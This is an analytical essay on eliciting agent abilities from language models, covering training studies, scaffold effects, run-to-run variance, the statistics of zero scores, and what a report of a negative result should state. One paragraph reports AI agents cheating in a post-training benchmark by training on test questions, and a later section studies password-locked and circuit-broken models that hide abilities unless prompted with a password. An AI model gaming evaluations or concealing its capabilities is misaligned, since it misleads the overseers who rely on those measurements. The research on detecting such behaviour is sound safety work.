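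### The missing test of a base model

None of the newer results shows that a base model can run subagents after reading examples. GPT-5, Gemini and the Qwen models in these experiments had all learned to follow instructions, and most had learned to call tools. The Conductor was trained to delegate. We can't infer a base model's performance from their scores, especially since the recursive scaffold raised one post-trained model's score by 16 points and lowered another's by seven. The experiment with code-davinci-002 is direct evidence about a base model, but it only covers splitting short questions among handlers that people had prepared.

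A proper test would give a base model a few complete demonstrations of delegation in a plain-text layout such as ASAP's, with a post-trained model as the subagent. If the base model filled both roles, a failure could come from either. The comparison would be the same base model working alone, with demonstrations of solo work and the same token budget. Some tasks should need a different division from those in the demonstrations, to distinguish a model that can divide a task itself from one that copies the example. The researchers would also need to know whether the pretraining data contained records of orchestrators. Some recent base models may already have been trained on many such records, since NVIDIA used trajectories from Claude Code, which can start subagents, in mid-training.

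## How much training does what prompt examples do not

When prompt examples fail and a short course of training succeeds, the training may only have brought out an ability the model already had. METR's category of spurious failures relies on this idea. A hundred training records, like the examples in a prompt, can't contain most of what a good agent knows. But if the model needs a million records, it probably learned the skill from them.

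The size of a training set shows how much training was needed only if the model had no agent training to begin with, but the studies with the smallest training sets started from post-trained models. The number of examples can also understate the training. A hundred records can hold millions of tokens, and a model trained by reward may see three examples and then learn from thousands of its own attempts. Large amounts of training are even harder to interpret, because developers usually report how much they used, not how little would have been enough.

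### Seventy-eight records of finished work

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 78 records of an agent at work. Four doctoral students worked through 78 requests with GPT-5, repeating each one until it succeeded. Sixty came from developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. The main test was AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks such as building a chat program or comparing language models on a dataset. The researchers also trained the same model on three larger public sets of agent records.

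| Training data | Records | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% |
| AFM, web agents | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| AFM, coding agents | 10,000 | 47.8% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents need well-chosen demonstrations rather than large numbers of them. But they trained the post-trained version of GLM-4.5, which was already an agent. The result shows that a small number of demonstrations can improve a trained agent on these ten tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about base models.

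The 78 training records average 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in all, which is hundreds of times as much text as two worked examples in a prompt. They also closely resemble the test, AgencyBench: they cover the same two kinds of work, software development and research, and come from the same command-line scaffold. The paper illustrates its requests with a game of Gomoku (five in a row) that the agent builds in five stages, and one of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build a Gomoku game in much the same way. If that request was among the 78, the model was trained on a task very similar to one in the test.

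The gain on other tests was much smaller. The model's average over seven scores for tool use, coding and scientific computing rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. The published averages, 43.0% and 57.2%, also include AgencyBench. Without the command-line scaffold, both versions did better on these seven scores, and the gap between them shrank to about one point.

Training on two of the larger datasets made GLM-4.5 worse at AgencyBench, so the content of the records evidently mattered more than their number. *LIMIT* (2023) reports a similar result for chat assistants. Models trained on 1,000 examples from LIMA, a small curated set, beat models trained on much larger sets when GPT-4 judged the answers, but did worse on standard tests. On those tests, models trained on 1,000 examples drawn from a set of 56,200 could do as well as models trained on the whole set. A small training set seems to be enough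 when it resembles the test, but that does not show that the model had the ability before training.

### Taking the examples away during training

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use examples in the prompt to produce the first successes that reinforcement learning needs, then remove the examples as training goes on. They call the method ICRL.

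Training starts with three demonstrations, written by GPT-5.2, of answering a question with a search engine. The model attempts each training question eight times, and software scores every attempt:

```
reward    = 0.8 × correct + 0.2 × format
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight attempts) / their standard deviation
```

"Correct" is 1 if the answer matches exactly and 0 otherwise. "Format" starts at 1 and loses points for faults like a missing answer tag (0.5) or never searching (0.1). Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing about answering that question, so examples that produce a few early successes help. The researchers exclude the text of the search results from training because the model didn't write it. They later cut the examples to two, and then to none.

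Training started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 because these follow instructions well and so learn faster and more stably. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on five sets of difficult questions.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 14.5% | 19.8% |
| Search-o1 (prompting only) | 25.7% | 23.2% |
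| Search-R1 (reward training without examples) | 31.1% | 38.2% |
| ICRL | 40.2% | 49.1% |

A version with 14 billion parameters scored 51.8%, against 31.2% for the same model reasoning step by step without a tool.

The comparison does not include a score for the untrained model with the same three demonstrations, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the examples and how much from the training. Search quality may also account for some of the lead. The paper mentions both live Google results and a keyword-matching program, but it is unclear which each system used.

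Each update uses 512 attempts, eight at each of 64 questions, so the model soon learned from far more of its own text than the three demonstrations contained. The examples replaced a stage of imitation training, and seem to have done so quite well. O²-Searcher, a system of the same size that imitates records before its reward training, averaged 37.3%, compared with 40.2% for ICRL. Most of that difference comes from one set of questions, TriviaQA, and the two systems were almost level on the other four. On competition mathematics with a Python tool, a system that began with imitation training beat ICRL by 2.9 points on one year's problems and trailed it by 2.4 points on another's.

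The schedule for removing the examples made a large difference. When Ye and colleagues added a stage with one demonstration between the stages with two and none, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA fell from 75.4% to 20.8%. They think the extra stage taught the model to stop searching too early. But the model had scored 40.8% by answering directly before any training, so the training may have failed in some more general way. Someone who tried only this schedule might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the skill from so few examples.

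### More tool calls, but not better ones

*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* uses no examples of tool use. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search tool and a translator. They had it answer questions, then trained it on the attempts that ended in a correct answer.

When the training data included only correct attempts in which the model had used a tool, the model learned to overuse tools. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers with a tool call rose from 7% to 75%, and accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. The model could already answer many of these questions without tools, but every training example contained a tool call, so it had no examples of when not to use one.

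Training on correct attempts without a tool as well undid most of the damage. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, this version scored 35.3%, compared with 33.1% before training and 31.6% for the untrained model without tools. So a little training easily changed how often the model called a tool but hardly improved what it got out of the calls, and a count of tool calls alone would have greatly overstated the benefit.

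*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) used far more data, drawn from three public datasets of tool calls with between about 10,000 and 56,000 training examples each. It compared imitation training, reward training, and one followed by the other on six post-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the recorded calls.

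On new examples from the dataset used in training, imitation did best in 15 of 18 comparisons. On tests from a different dataset, reward training won slightly more often than imitation, but its average lead was less than a point. These tests favour imitation because the model has to reproduce one recorded answer. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment with dependent searches, imitation did worse than reward training.

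Imitation training raised the largest model's scores from 78.3% to 88.7% on one dataset, from 28.5% to 32.9% on another and from 44.8% to 46.9% on the third. The model already did well on the first dataset before this training and improved only slightly on the other two, so a large amount of training does not mean that the ability had been missing.

The models probably learned some habits specific to the dataset they were trained on. After imitation training on the first dataset, the smallest model scored 85.6% on it, higher than the largest model before training, though it had probably not become the better tool user. When Laskar and colleagues trained the smallest model on a different dataset instead, its score on the first fell from 66.0% to 45.5%.

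Most of the imitation training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, LoRA beat training all the weights by 3.5 to 7.6 points on all three datasets. Training all the weights left the model worse than before on two of them. This is decent evidence that, in a post-trained model, good tool training mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. But the comparison covers only one model size, and training all the weights might have worked better with different settings.

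### Ten hours with a base model

PostTrainBench comes closer to the original question because it starts from base models. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built it to test whether AI agents can do post-training by themselves. The agent gets a small base model, a target test, one GPU and ten hours, and must find data and train the model to do as well as it can on the test. The benchmark uses four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling. In the function-calling test, the model is given a request and a function description, and must write one call with exactly the right arguments.

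The main score is an average weighted toward tests on which official post-training adds fewer points. Rank and colleagues also tested the base models with examples in the prompt. Function calling is excluded from the last column below, which uses the published weights. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that plans its training from a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of its recipe at a time. The system has the highest score in two comparisons published in November 2026.

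| Version of the four base models | All seven tests | Function calling | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, mostly without examples | 7.5% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Untrained, with examples | 18.1% | 1.7% | 19.4% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 (best agent, March 2026) | 23.2% | 75.9% | 18.9% |
| Trained by TrainExplorer (November 2026) | 39.0% | 92.0% | 34.7% |
| Official post-trained versions | 51.1% | 85.0% | 48.4% |

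The best agent of March 2026 trained the base models for up to ten hours, but outside function calling this raised their scores no more than a few examples in the prompt did. Much of the gain from both probably came from getting the models to answer in the right format. On science questions with four options, the base models scored 8.5% without examples, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and 22.6% with them. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% on the main score just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers properly, and TrainExplorer has scored well above that.

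Function calling is the only test on which examples did almost nothing and training produced nearly all the improvement, but this isn't strong evidence for the training view because the low scores with examples probably come from the test setup. Three of the four base models scored zero, and Gemma-3-4B scored 6.7%. One of the zeros belongs to Qwen3-4B, which solved 67.7% of the HumanEval programming problems with examples in its prompt, so it should be able to write a function call at least occasionally. Wu and colleagues also found that the base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote tool calls well on another benchmark. For the runs with examples, Rank and colleagues dropped the chat format they used everywhere else, and the grading software may not have recognised calls written in plain text.

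The improvement after training is easier to believe because it appears with several different trainers. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol brought the base models to 94.4%. TrainExplorer brought even the smallest base model to 94%, and to at least 91% with either of the system's two main features switched off. The same model answered only 6.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly. Training lasted ten hours on one GPU, while official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, so the contrast is consistent with the idea that the base models were already close to being able to write function calls but not to solve hard mathematics problems. It is unknown how many tool calls their pretraining data contained, and writing a single call is only a small part of finishing a task.

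Ten hours can be enough to train on tens of thousands of examples. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 was training Gemma-3-4B to write Python. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time. Gemma solved 28.7% of the problems after training on 20,000 examples, and 37.3% after two passes through 30,000. Before this training, it had solved 0.5% with examples in its prompt.

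Some agents also cheated. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test's own questions, which are stored online under the label "train". Claude Opus 4.6 copied two test questions into its training data and labelled them as exact copies. If the judging model detects cheating in a run, that run gets the untrained model's score. A low average can therefore mean that an agent broke the rules, and a high one may include cheating that the judge missed.

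The results depend heavily on who does the training. GPT-5.4 working in Codex brought the four base models to 23.6% on function calling. With AutoTrainess, a set of tools and workflows that build in human knowledge of training, it brought them to 96.8%. The base models and the time limit were the same, so the lower figure reflects GPT-5.4's skill as a trainer more than the base models' potential.

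That skill can also improve with fairly little training, at least in a model that is already an agent. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on 1,240 examples taken from 324 sessions in which stronger models had trained other models. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, and its score on a shorter version of the benchmark rose from 5.8% to 53.3%, about level with GPT-5.5. The shorter version has only four tests, one of them function calling, and gives full marks for matching the official model, so an agent that learns to train models to call functions well can gain up to 25 points from that test alone.

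Before training, Gao and colleagues removed sessions that contained common mistakes. One such mistake is when the agent fine-tunes a base model without setting the token that marks the end of an answer, so the finished model never stops writing. A developer who made this mistake could train for the full ten hours, see a very low score, and wrongly conclude that the base model needed far more training.

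## What a low score proves

When a model completes a task, it has shown that it can do so, unless it guessed, cheated or looked up the answer. When it fails, it may lack the ability, but the failure may also come from the prompt, the scaffold, the training recipe or bad luck. A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes an exception. Some coding agents had web access in early runs, and in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the real repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs.

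How far a score falls below the model's ability depends on what counts as a fair test. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets. It possesses the ability if it would do the task well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French dictionary is not. On this definition, the elicitation gap is

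```
gap = success rate in the best reasonable set-up
      − success rate in the set-up tested
```

Testers can't calculate the first term because they can't try every set-up. If they find a better one, they can show only that the gap was at least as large as the improvement. It is also debatable which set-ups are reasonable for an agent. A demonstration of a different task is surely reasonable. A record of the same task that stops just before the last edit is closer to the dictionary, and ASAP's three opening steps are in between.

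### How far a score can move with the same weights

In August 2026, an agent (Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code) had four GPUs and 100 hours to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base to repair software and work at a command line. According to the published record, msr-spare's *msr-agentic-ptb-opus-high*, the model scored 5.00% under one protocol and 9.10% under another before this training. The record describes the first protocol only as running up to 32 attempts at once, and the second as averaging two attempts per task. Neither protocol should change what the model can do. An overloaded server may have lowered the first score, but the record gives no cause.

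The scores appear to come from SWE-bench Verified. Under ASAP, the same base model solved 22 to 33% of the tasks in that benchmark, though it was given opening steps and hints. Someone who saw only the 5% score would have badly underestimated this model, which is probably record-rich.

Post-trained models can lose as much when a scaffold doesn't suit them. OpenAI reported that its open model gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 26%. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that, in the leaderboard's logs, the model called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. The model had probably learned to edit files with that tool in training, rather than hallucinated it.

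Mavrin then worked with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. To find out which tools it would call by default, he prompted it without defining any and recorded its attempted calls. He supplied those tools and wrote a scaffold that used the model's own message format instead of converting messages to the usual format. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%. At a lower reasoning setting, it solved 53.3%, compared with OpenAI's 53.2%.

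These are close matches, but Mavrin did not run gpt-oss-20b in an ordinary scaffold for comparison, so the size of the improvement is a guess based on the larger model's leaderboard score. His scaffold also retried malformed calls up to ten times, which many scaffolds don't do.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) made a more controlled comparison and registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. Five post-trained models attempted 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was the usual ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds.

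| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, with faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On Level 2, Opus answered 56% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Some runs stopped because the testing software couldn't read a reply from Anthropic's service. Most of them used the two newer scaffolds, so counting them as failures hides much of the difference. But the fault involved fetching web pages, and questions that need many pages may be harder than average. If so, excluding those runs overstates the difference.

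It is also unclear how much of the 28 points comes from the way the scaffold organised the work. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Both clearly beat ReAct with Opus, so the tools may explain a good part of the gap. Each gap in the table is the best of three scores minus the worst, so chance alone would produce a positive number and may account for GPT-5.5's gaps.

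Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models this was true on Level 1, but on Level 2 the most capable one had the largest elicitation gap. A developer therefore can't assume that the gap will close as models improve.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found large scaffold effects in data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection of agent tests. When they took price into account, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. But most of the scaffolds were built for a single test, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the test.

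Other comparisons found much smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven post-trained models in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. On a set of 445 tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, reports average scaffold effects of less than one point, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points.

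Liu and Han did find some large differences between scaffolds. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the largest score gaps come from something missing or broken in the setup. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Once a scaffold works properly with a model, switching to another good one usually changes the score little. A chat scaffold often doesn't work properly with a base model, so the base model's low scores there deserve more suspicion than those of a trained agent in a familiar scaffold.

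### Variation between identical runs

Some of the difference between two scores is due to chance. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured how much on four scientific tasks. In one, the agent had to estimate how far the light of distant galaxies had shifted towards red, which it could do by finding a published specialist model on the computer and writing code to run it. The researchers varied how much information the agent got, whether it reasoned, how firmly the prompt told it to check its work, how much time it had, and which of three post-trained Qwen3.5 models it used. This gave 432 set-ups for each task, and they ran each one five times.

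In 42% of the set-ups, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between set-ups explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and the other 53.9% came from repeating the same set-up. With failed attempts included, the second figure was about 61%. Averaging over k runs shrinks this chance variation:

```
reliability = between / (between + within / k)
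```

Here "between" is the variation between set-ups, "within" is the variation between repeats of the same set-up, and reliability is the share of the variation in averaged scores that reflects real differences between set-ups. Reliability is 0.46 for one run and 0.461 / (0.461 + 0.539 / 5), or 0.81, for the average of five. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs for comparing set-ups.

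The effect of chance differs between tests. In the simulated marketplace of *Business Arena* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that running the same model again in the same scaffold changed a task's outcome about 21% of the time. On average, models succeeded in 49.2% of attempts, but they solved 65.6% of the tasks at least once in three runs and only 32.9% in all three. A report could therefore accurately give the success rate as about two-thirds or about one-third, depending on whether it counts tasks solved at least once or only those solved every time.

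The selection of tasks can also mislead. The agent that trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base at first measured a gain of 3.5 points on the first 200 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark lists its tasks alphabetically, which groups them by software project, so these were not a random sample. On all 500 tasks the gain was 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.6 to +3.3, so there may have been no gain. Two runs with the same weights and scaffold differed by about 1.1 points, which is more than the gain.

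The same base model reached 24.6% on this benchmark after light fine-tuning by Qin and colleagues, so training can improve it. The 100-hour run applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which rarely succeeded, so there was little success to reinforce. The lack of improvement is probably due more to the training method than to the model.

Small tests also miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of five points about four times in five.

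More runs reduce chance variation, but they don't correct for a mistake the agent makes every time. One of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks was a set of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The general-purpose model could answer 96.7% correctly by itself, while the specialist model on the computer answered 67.1% correctly. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. With more than 2,000 runs, that average is very precise, but it is still 28 points below what the general-purpose model could score by itself.

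### What no successes in 60 attempts means

Suppose a base model fails all of 60 tasks, with one attempt at each. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049
```

A model that succeeds on 4.9% of attempts would fail 60 in a row about one time in 20. To bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate below 1%, a tester would need 299 failures in a row. When every attempt fails, three divided by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

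A success rate just under 5% can matter to someone who can make many attempts and check the results automatically, for instance by running a program's tests.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the 60 attempts are five at each of 12 tasks, and the model always does the same on a given task, there are only 12 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. If a parser rejects everything the model writes, all 60 attempts fail for the same reason, and we learn almost nothing about the model. Assuming independence would, for example, put GLM-4.5's rate below about 1.2% on the basis of its puzzling zero in APTBench.

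Even when the attempts are independent, the limit applies only to this prompt, this scaffold and tasks like these. Statistics can't show how the model would do in another setup. To find that out, researchers need cases where they know the model has the ability.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately created such cases by fine-tuning a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

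Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. In programming and mathematics, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But when many of the examples were wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, adding more of them did not recover full performance.

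Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever succeeded.

Greenblatt and colleagues say less about prompting, but they note that examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough on multiple-choice questions. However, they had trained the model to answer badly with a correctly answered example in the prompt, so it had learned to disregard such examples.

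*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, introduced circuit-broken models, which are password-locked models meant to be harder to unlock. Developers also train these models' hidden states to differ when the password is missing. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several ways of recovering the ability in both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. In the "answer started" column, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's answer.

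| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Answer started | Fine-tuning, all weights | Fine-tuning, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, Mistral base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| Password-locked, Mistral instruct | 51.4 | 50.3 | 17.8 | 21.5 |
| Circuit-broken, Mistral base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| Circuit-broken, Mistral instruct | 28.1 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 34.0 |

Prompt examples did far better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models but far worse on the circuit-broken model made from Mistral's base version. Nothing in the table worked well on the last model. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which adjusts a small set of the model's components, got it to 39.2%.

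Fine-tuning probably did poorly on the password-locked models because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples in their main experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for questions of this type, so the two papers probably don't contradict each other. With so few examples, the results also varied greatly from one training run to the next.

Niyigaba and colleagues also prompted four ordinary post-trained models to give wrong answers. On MMLU exam questions, five correctly answered examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73%, while fine-tuning raised it to 64%. The same number of examples lowered a Mistral model's score from 24% to 16%, but fine-tuning raised it to 68%. Examples hardly changed Llama 3.3 70B's score (20%), but fine-tuning with LoRA raised it to 74%. gpt-oss-20b still scored 47% when told to answer wrongly, and reached 51% with examples and 62% with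 fine-tuning.

If a score of 50% counts as recovery, prompt examples succeeded in four of these eight cases, fine-tuning in five, and at least one of the two in seven. The cutoff is arbitrary and the cases are few, but the results show that the two methods often fail on different models. A tester who tries only one can easily miss an ability that the other would have revealed.

It is uncertain how far this applies to agents, because none of these experiments involved tools or long tasks. The hidden ability may also have been unusually easy to bring out, since the researchers had either just trained it into the models or left it intact and told the models not to use it. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a small model to be locked from the start, instead of locking it afterwards, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. They say their results are less informative about ordinary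 elicitation failures than about deliberate hiding. A base model isn't hiding anything, but if it has the skills of an agent, it may never have used them together.

### When failure is evidence of absence

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. Taken to its extreme, this argument would make failed elicitation almost worthless as evidence. The argument has some support, since layout strongly affects base models' scores.

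But the same argument would protect any claim about any model. Nobody has tried every prompt on GPT-3 either, and few people think it could repair software for hours if only someone found the right one. A search that would probably have found an ability, and didn't, is evidence that the ability isn't there. How strong the evidence is depends on how good the search was:

```
odds after = odds before × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × ... × (1 − dm)
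```

The odds are the odds that the model has the ability, and each d is the chance that one method would reveal the ability if the model had it. The formula assumes that the methods fail independently. If the odds start even and each method has a 50% chance of finding the ability when it exists, four failures lower the probability that the model has it to 6%. If each method has only a 10% chance, four failures lower that probability to 40%.

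People who disagree about a negative result often disagree about how likely a model with the ability was to score low anyway. Someone who thinks that base models are very sensitive to layout will expect any one prompt to fail even if the model has the ability, and will learn little when it does. Repeated failures are stronger evidence when the methods differ. Ten prompts in a chat format that the model can't follow will all fail for the same reason, so they count for little more than one. Plain text, a different scaffold and a little fine-tuning are less likely to share a weakness.

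Testers can check how good their search is by running the same base model, in the same layout, on tasks that it can almost certainly do, such as listing the files in a folder. If it fails those too, the set-up is probably at fault. Yu and colleagues' nearly finished repairs served as a similar check. DeepSeek V4 Pro's base version did well enough on them that its score of zero on whole tasks is poor evidence that it cannot repair software. Running a post-trained model in the scaffold checks that the tools and the grading work, but not that a base model can follow the layout.

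By this standard, negative results on base models are often weak evidence. METR, for example, tested GPT-4's base version after only a day or two of work on the prompt. Negative results are stronger evidence when a trained agent keeps failing in several scaffolds known to suit it because, judging by Liu and Han's comparisons, one more good scaffold would seldom add more than a few points.

How much a failure proves also depends on the claim being tested. If many different prompts repeatedly fail, that counts against the claim that prompt examples can turn a model into an agent, even if the model succeeds after a little fine-tuning. But success after fine-tuning would disprove a safety evaluator's claim that the model cannot be made dangerous.

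### What a report of a negative result should state

A report of a low score should state which model failed, whether it had any post-training, and whether its earlier training data contained records of agents. It should include the full prompt with its demonstrations, the layout, the tools, and the limits on steps and tokens. It should also say how the testers chose the tasks, how many attempts the model made at each, and how much repeated runs differed. If the model never succeeded, the report should give an upper limit on the success rate, which is more informative than zero alone.

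The report should also explain how the attempts ended. Server errors, unreadable tool calls, unsubmitted work and wrong repairs can all score zero, but they mean very different things. Someone should read a sample of the raw output before publication, which is often the quickest way to find a broken parser.

The report should list every elicitation method the testers tried, including those that lowered the score, and roughly how long they spent on elicitation. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best score to measure the most a model can do. This is sensible, but the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the testers should rerun the winning set-up on new tasks.

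An invented example shows how little space most of this takes:

The base version of Model A attempted 60 randomly chosen repair tasks once in each of four set-ups and solved none, so its success rate in each is probably below 5%. The set-ups used either a chat or a plain-text layout, with one or three demonstrations of other tasks, and two people spent three weeks developing them. Model A's developer has not said whether its training data included records of agents. In plain text, 96% of its tool calls were valid, and it completed 19 of 20 one-step tasks. In chat, most of its calls were invalid, so the chat results are weak evidence of whether it can do the repairs. No attempt ended in a server error. In most plain-text attempts, the model edited the wrong file and did not try again after the tests failed. Examples in the prompt did not get Model A to finish any of these repairs, but it solved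 7 of the 60 after fine-tuning on only 500 records of other repairs.
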